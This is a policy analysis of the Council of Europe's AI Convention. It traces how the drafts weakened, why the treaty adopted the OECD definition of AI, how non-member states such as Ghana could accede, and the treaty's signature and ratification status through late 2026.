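The Explanatory Report also states that the Convention is not meant to create new human rights. According to Hoxtell, this may limit what the treaty achieves, but judges can apply rights they already know, such as privacy, to a new technology. Governments cannot use weak domestic law as an excuse, because the report limits references to domestic law to cases where that law protects people better than international law does.

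The January 2023 draft required any interference with human rights by a public authority's AI to be lawful and "necessary in a democratic society", a test familiar from the European Convention on Human Rights. This requirement applied whichever treaties a state had joined. The draft also gave people a right to have a human review certain decisions. By December, negotiators had removed the common test from the general obligations and replaced the right to human review with "effective procedural guarantees" under whatever law applied. Stoyanova concludes from the successive drafts that negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection.

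These changes suited states outside the European system, but a European government that wanted more freedom could have favoured them as well.

The preamble's reference to data protection is easier to link to non-European concerns, though only by inference. In January 2023 the preamble cited the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention as an example of a treaty that confers privacy rights. A state that had never joined that convention might have worried about appearing to endorse it. The December draft offered three options, one of which limited the reference to parties to the 1981 convention. The final text takes milder wording from another option, referring to these rights "as applicable and conferred, for example," by the 1981 convention.

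### Using existing law

The January 2023 draft required each Party to take "the necessary measures in its domestic legislation", which suggested that many would need new laws. The July draft changed this to "maintain and take" measures, and by December it was "adopt or maintain". The final treaty uses the December wording in Article 1(2) and in many of the individual obligations.

In practice, a government can comply with the convention through rules it already has. If a ministry uses AI to choose between job applicants, an existing law against discrimination may be enough, even if it never mentions AI. The Explanatory Report also accepts administrative measures, court decisions and non-binding guidance. This was equally convenient for the Biden administration, which could not count on Congress to pass an AI law, and for the EU, which was completing the AI Act. No source attributes the phrase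 to either.

Under the Explanatory Report's reading of Article 4, a government that chooses to "maintain" its existing protections must still review them and ensure that they are "sufficient and effective" for AI. A discrimination law that gave applicants no way to find out why an algorithm rejected them might fail that test, but the government makes the first assessment itself.

### Why the treaty uses the OECD definition

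The committee tried several definitions of an AI system. The one in the January 2023 draft covered algorithmic systems that perform functions "commonly associated with" human intelligence and that assist or replace human judgement. The July version dropped the comparison with human intelligence and let the Conference of the Parties interpret the definition as technology changed.

On 8 November 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its definition of an AI system. By the December draft, the committee had adopted the new definition almost word for word, and it became Article 2. It describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The emphasis on inference separates AI from simpler software that only follows rules written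 by people.

The Explanatory Report gives two main reasons for using the OECD's definition of AI, which are the quality of the OECD's work and the value of having the same terms in different countries' rules. With a shared definition, a government need not treat a system as AI under one instrument but not under another. Governments may make the definition more precise in their own law, but they may not narrow it.

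Hoxtell reports that companies had lobbied for a clear and narrow definition in line with the OECD's. The civil society letter of July 2023 asked for a broad one. The final definition aligns with the OECD's, as the companies wanted, but the Explanatory Report describes it as a "broad understanding" of AI. Stoyanova notes that it also matches the definition in the EU's AI Act. Seven of the eleven observer states belong to the OECD, as do most EU countries, so delegations on both sides of the Atlantic had reason to support the definition.

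## How states outside Europe can join, and which have

Most of these terms made the treaty easier for governments outside Europe to accept, but those governments also need a legal way to join. The treaty's preamble calls for "a globally applicable legal framework" and refers to extending co-operation to "other States that share the same values". Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, used almost the same phrase when the ministers adopted the text. Both statements describe a treaty for like-minded governments on every continent rather than for all governments. Leblanc, in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*, saw the aim of the "broadest possible acceptance" already reflected in the make-up of the negotiating committee.

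### The cybercrime and data protection treaties

States from other continents had already joined two older Council of Europe treaties. At least 76 states have joined the Cybercrime Convention of 2001, also called the Budapest Convention. Since the Council of Europe has 46 members, at least 30 of those states come from outside it. All 46 members and nine non-members have ratified Convention 108, the data protection treaty of 1981. One of the nine is Russia, which ratified while it was still a member. Three others (Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay) later helped to negotiate the AI Convention.

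The Cybercrime Convention may be too hopeful a model. As soon as a state joins it, its police can ask other Parties to preserve or hand over electronic evidence. Parties to the AI Convention will exchange information and are encouraged to co-operate, but most of their obligations are domestic. A country with little AI regulation therefore has less to gain by joining quickly.

### Two ways to join

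A state that negotiated the treaty can sign it at any time and then ratify it, formally agreeing to be legally bound. Any other state outside the Council of Europe must wait for the treaty to enter into force and then be invited to accede, which means joining without having signed.

| | The eleven observer states | Other states outside the Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Article 30 | Article 31 |
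| When they can start | Since 5 September 2024 | After the treaty enters into force |
| Whose agreement they need | Nobody's | Every Party's, and the Committee of Ministers' |
| How they become Parties | Signature, then ratification | Invitation, then accession |
| Deadline | None | Five years from the invitation |

The Committee of Ministers decides on an invitation by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all its members. Every Party with a seat on the committee must vote in favour.

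### How Ghana would join

Ghana became an observer in the CAI on 30 April 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Ghana Becomes Second African State to Join CAI as an Observer* (2025). Cameroon was the first African state to do so. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* also lists Ecuador as an observer. None of the three counts as a negotiating state.

Ghana joined the committee more than a year after it had approved the draft treaty. By then it was working mainly on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ghana could contribute to that work, but its seat did not give it the right to sign the treaty. The CAI's mandate ended in 2025, and its successor, a committee on new digital technologies, first met in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

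The Council of Europe's Treaty Office described the accession procedure in January 2025. If the Convention were in force and Ghana wanted to join, the steps would be:

1. Ghana's foreign minister, or a diplomat acting on the government's instructions, writes to the Secretary General to ask for an invitation. The Committee of Ministers could also invite Ghana on its own initiative, but states usually ask.
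2. The Secretariat consults all 46 member states, including those that have not ratified the treaty, and any Parties from outside the organisation.
3. A group of the ministers' representatives that handles legal co-operation examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers. Every Party must agree to the invitation.
4. Ghana has five years to use the invitation.
5. Ghana deposits its instrument of accession in Strasbourg, along with its declaration on private companies. If it did so on 10 May, it would become a Party on 1 September.

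Ghana would probably face little resistance to joining the AI Convention. It already belongs to the Cybercrime Convention, which also requires every Party's consent before an outside state can join. The main obstacle is that Ghana cannot be invited until enough other governments have ratified the AI Convention.

### Is the treaty open to any state?

Article 30 allows non-member states to sign the treaty only if they took part in drafting it. Council of Europe officials have sometimes described the treaty as more open than that. Mario Hernández Ramos, the Spanish academic who chaired the CAI after Schneider, wrongly stated on the Council of Europe's page about the committee that non-member states could sign "regardless of having been part of the CAI" during the negotiation.

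A February announcement by the Council of Europe (2025) was closer to the text. It said that countries "from all over the world" would be eligible to join once the treaty was in force, but did not mention that they would need an invitation or that unanimity was required. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accurately stated that the Committee of Ministers "may" invite other states under the Article 31 procedure.

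A single Party can block an applicant without giving a reason. If Canada ratified, it could do this even though it has no seat on the Committee of Ministers. The EU, which has ratified, will have the same power. Individual EU governments will not have it as long as they leave membership to the Union, but they hold 27 of the 46 seats on the Committee of Ministers and could together prevent a two-thirds majority.

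The AI Convention is open to any state that no Party objects to. The growth of the Cybercrime Convention suggests that governments seldom use such a veto, or at least that it need not stop a treaty from spreading. The AI Convention also encourages its Parties to help other states meet its terms and join. The veto may never matter for most countries, but it does for a country such as China, whose application at least one Party would be likely to oppose.

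### Five signatures from eleven states

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe treaty, including five of the eleven observer states. None of the five had ratified it.

| Observer state | Signed |
|---|---|
| Israel, United States | 5 September 2024 |
| Canada, Japan | 11 February 2025 |
| Uruguay | 2 September 2025 |
| Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru | Not signed |

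Canada and Japan signed the convention in Paris during the AI Action Summit. Uruguay became the first Latin American signatory when its ambassador to France signed in Strasbourg (Council of Europe, 2025).

The Treaty Database gives no reasons for the six missing signatures. Uruguay also joined the talks late and has signed, while Mexico and the Holy See had seats from early on and have not, so late arrival does not explain the pattern. A missing signature does not amount to a refusal, since states are still signing. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania all signed in 2026, and Albania's signature on 15 June brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

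Ratification can come long after signature. The United States signed the Cybercrime Convention in 2001 and ratified it in 2006. Japan ratified it in 2012 and Canada in 2015.

### The current American position

The United States signed the AI Convention under President Biden, and the October list still included its signature. Ratification is unlikely under President Trump, whose administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed efforts by international bodies to create frameworks for governing AI.

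In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) also reported that he was interested in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though he said the administration had not settled how to do this. He was speaking about international governance in general, and Nextgov reported no remark from him on the Convention.

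The American administration objects to international bodies setting the framework at all, and the concessions that American negotiators won on companies do not meet that objection. The treaty's terms should otherwise suit the administration. The treaty creates no supranational regulator and accepts voluntary measures for private companies, and in the same week as Helberg's remarks, the administration asked AI companies to submit unreleased models for security review voluntarily.

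### What entry into force still needs

The treaty enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The EU became the first to ratify on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the four further ratifications needed must include at least three by member states. According to the October list, none of the other signatories had ratified.

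EU countries are not expected to supply these ratifications. EU governments agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that "only the Union should become a party". (The Council of the European Union, where ministers from EU countries meet, is separate from the Council of Europe.) The legal reason is that only the EU can conclude international agreements that could affect common EU rules, and the Convention largely overlaps with the AI Act and other EU law. The European Commission made this argument in June 2025.

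The decision leaves 19 Council of Europe members that could ratify for themselves. Fifteen have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

At least three of these 19 states must ratify before the treaty can take effect. The fourth ratification could come from another of them or from an observer state. Ratification by Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay alone would not bring the treaty into force, but four European ratifications would.

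The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the last necessary ratification came on 15 January 2027, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. The Committee of Ministers could not invite Ghana, or any other state that had not negotiated the treaty, to join until then.

### What a non-member Party can and cannot do

A state outside the Council of Europe that becomes a Party gets a seat in the Conference of the Parties, where it can help interpret the treaty, discuss other governments' declarations and reservations, and ask for help in settling a dispute. It must also contribute to the cost of the Conference. Under Article 23, the state and the Committee of Ministers set the amount jointly. According to the Treaty Office, general financial rules from April 2022 also apply.

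A non-member Party has less control over changes to the treaty. It can propose an amendment, and the Conference gives an opinion on every proposal, but the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the amendment. Council of Europe members vote at that stage whether or not they have signed the treaty, so Türkiye would have a vote and Japan, even as a Party, would not.

Japan would still have some protection, because under Article 28 an approved amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it. A non-member Party can therefore block an amendment, but it needs the Committee of Ministers' approval to pass one. The Committee can also break off relations with a non-member Party over serious violations of human rights or the rule of law, and non-members have no vote on that decision either.

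The treaty does not specify how many votes each Party will have in the Conference. The Parties must settle this in rules of procedure, which they must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If it did, all 21 current signatories ratified, and every state had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes, a majority on its own, and the five signatories from outside Europe would hold five.

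Since the rules need consensus, any government that is a Party by the time they are adopted can resist the EU's plan to have 27 votes. This gives an observer state that wants to limit the EU's weight a reason to ratify early. If the EU fails to get the 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose letting EU countries join the Convention individually alongside the Union, which would give the EU side a similar number of votes. Those countries would probably join too late to help bring the treaty into force, because the Parties adopt the rules only after that happens.

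### Weaker duties and wider membership

Supporters of the compromises hoped that a modest treaty with many members would achieve more than a demanding one confined to Europe. The signatures offer some support for this view. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which reportedly threatened to stay out if the treaty bound companies, have all signed.

However, they might have accepted somewhat more, since the United States signed a text stricter than the opt-in model its negotiators had insisted on. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much further the other governments could have pushed.

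The argument's larger weakness is that signing the treaty does not bind anyone to its rules. More than two years after it opened for signature, only the EU has ratified it, and the EU did not need the concessions on companies. So far, no state outside Europe has made a binding commitment as a result of the compromises.

The disadvantages of the Convention's weaker terms fall mainly outside the EU. The European Commission argued that the Convention's "broader geographic reach" made it a chance to promote trustworthy AI beyond the Union. The AI Act already covers people in EU countries, so the treaty could add most in countries with no comparable law. But governments in those countries can also make the greatest use of the weaker terms.

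Governments could try to strengthen the treaty later, but every Party must accept an amendment, so a large membership would make that harder. The preamble leaves room for further agreements on specific issues, which might allow a smaller group to go ahead without the others. The treaty's principles may also have some influence without new obligations. In an article on the treaty, Stoyanova argues that they can guide how courts and other bodies interpret human rights standards when applying them to AI.

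Even if all eleven observer states ratified, the membership would have an obvious gap. China, India and the African states did not take part in the negotiation. Israel and Japan were the only participants from Asia. The only participants from the Global South were five Latin American countries, of which only Uruguay has signed. A fair objection is that governments representing most of the world's population had no say in a treaty meant to be globally applicable.

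China is absent partly because the negotiators decided to seek states with shared values. That is a weaker explanation for the absence of India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which hold competitive elections. Softer duties may do little to attract them, because they would be joining a text that others wrote and would have no vote when the Committee of Ministers considered amendments. Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana showed interest by taking seats in the CAI after the negotiation, but none of them can show whether it wants to be bound until four more signatories ratify.
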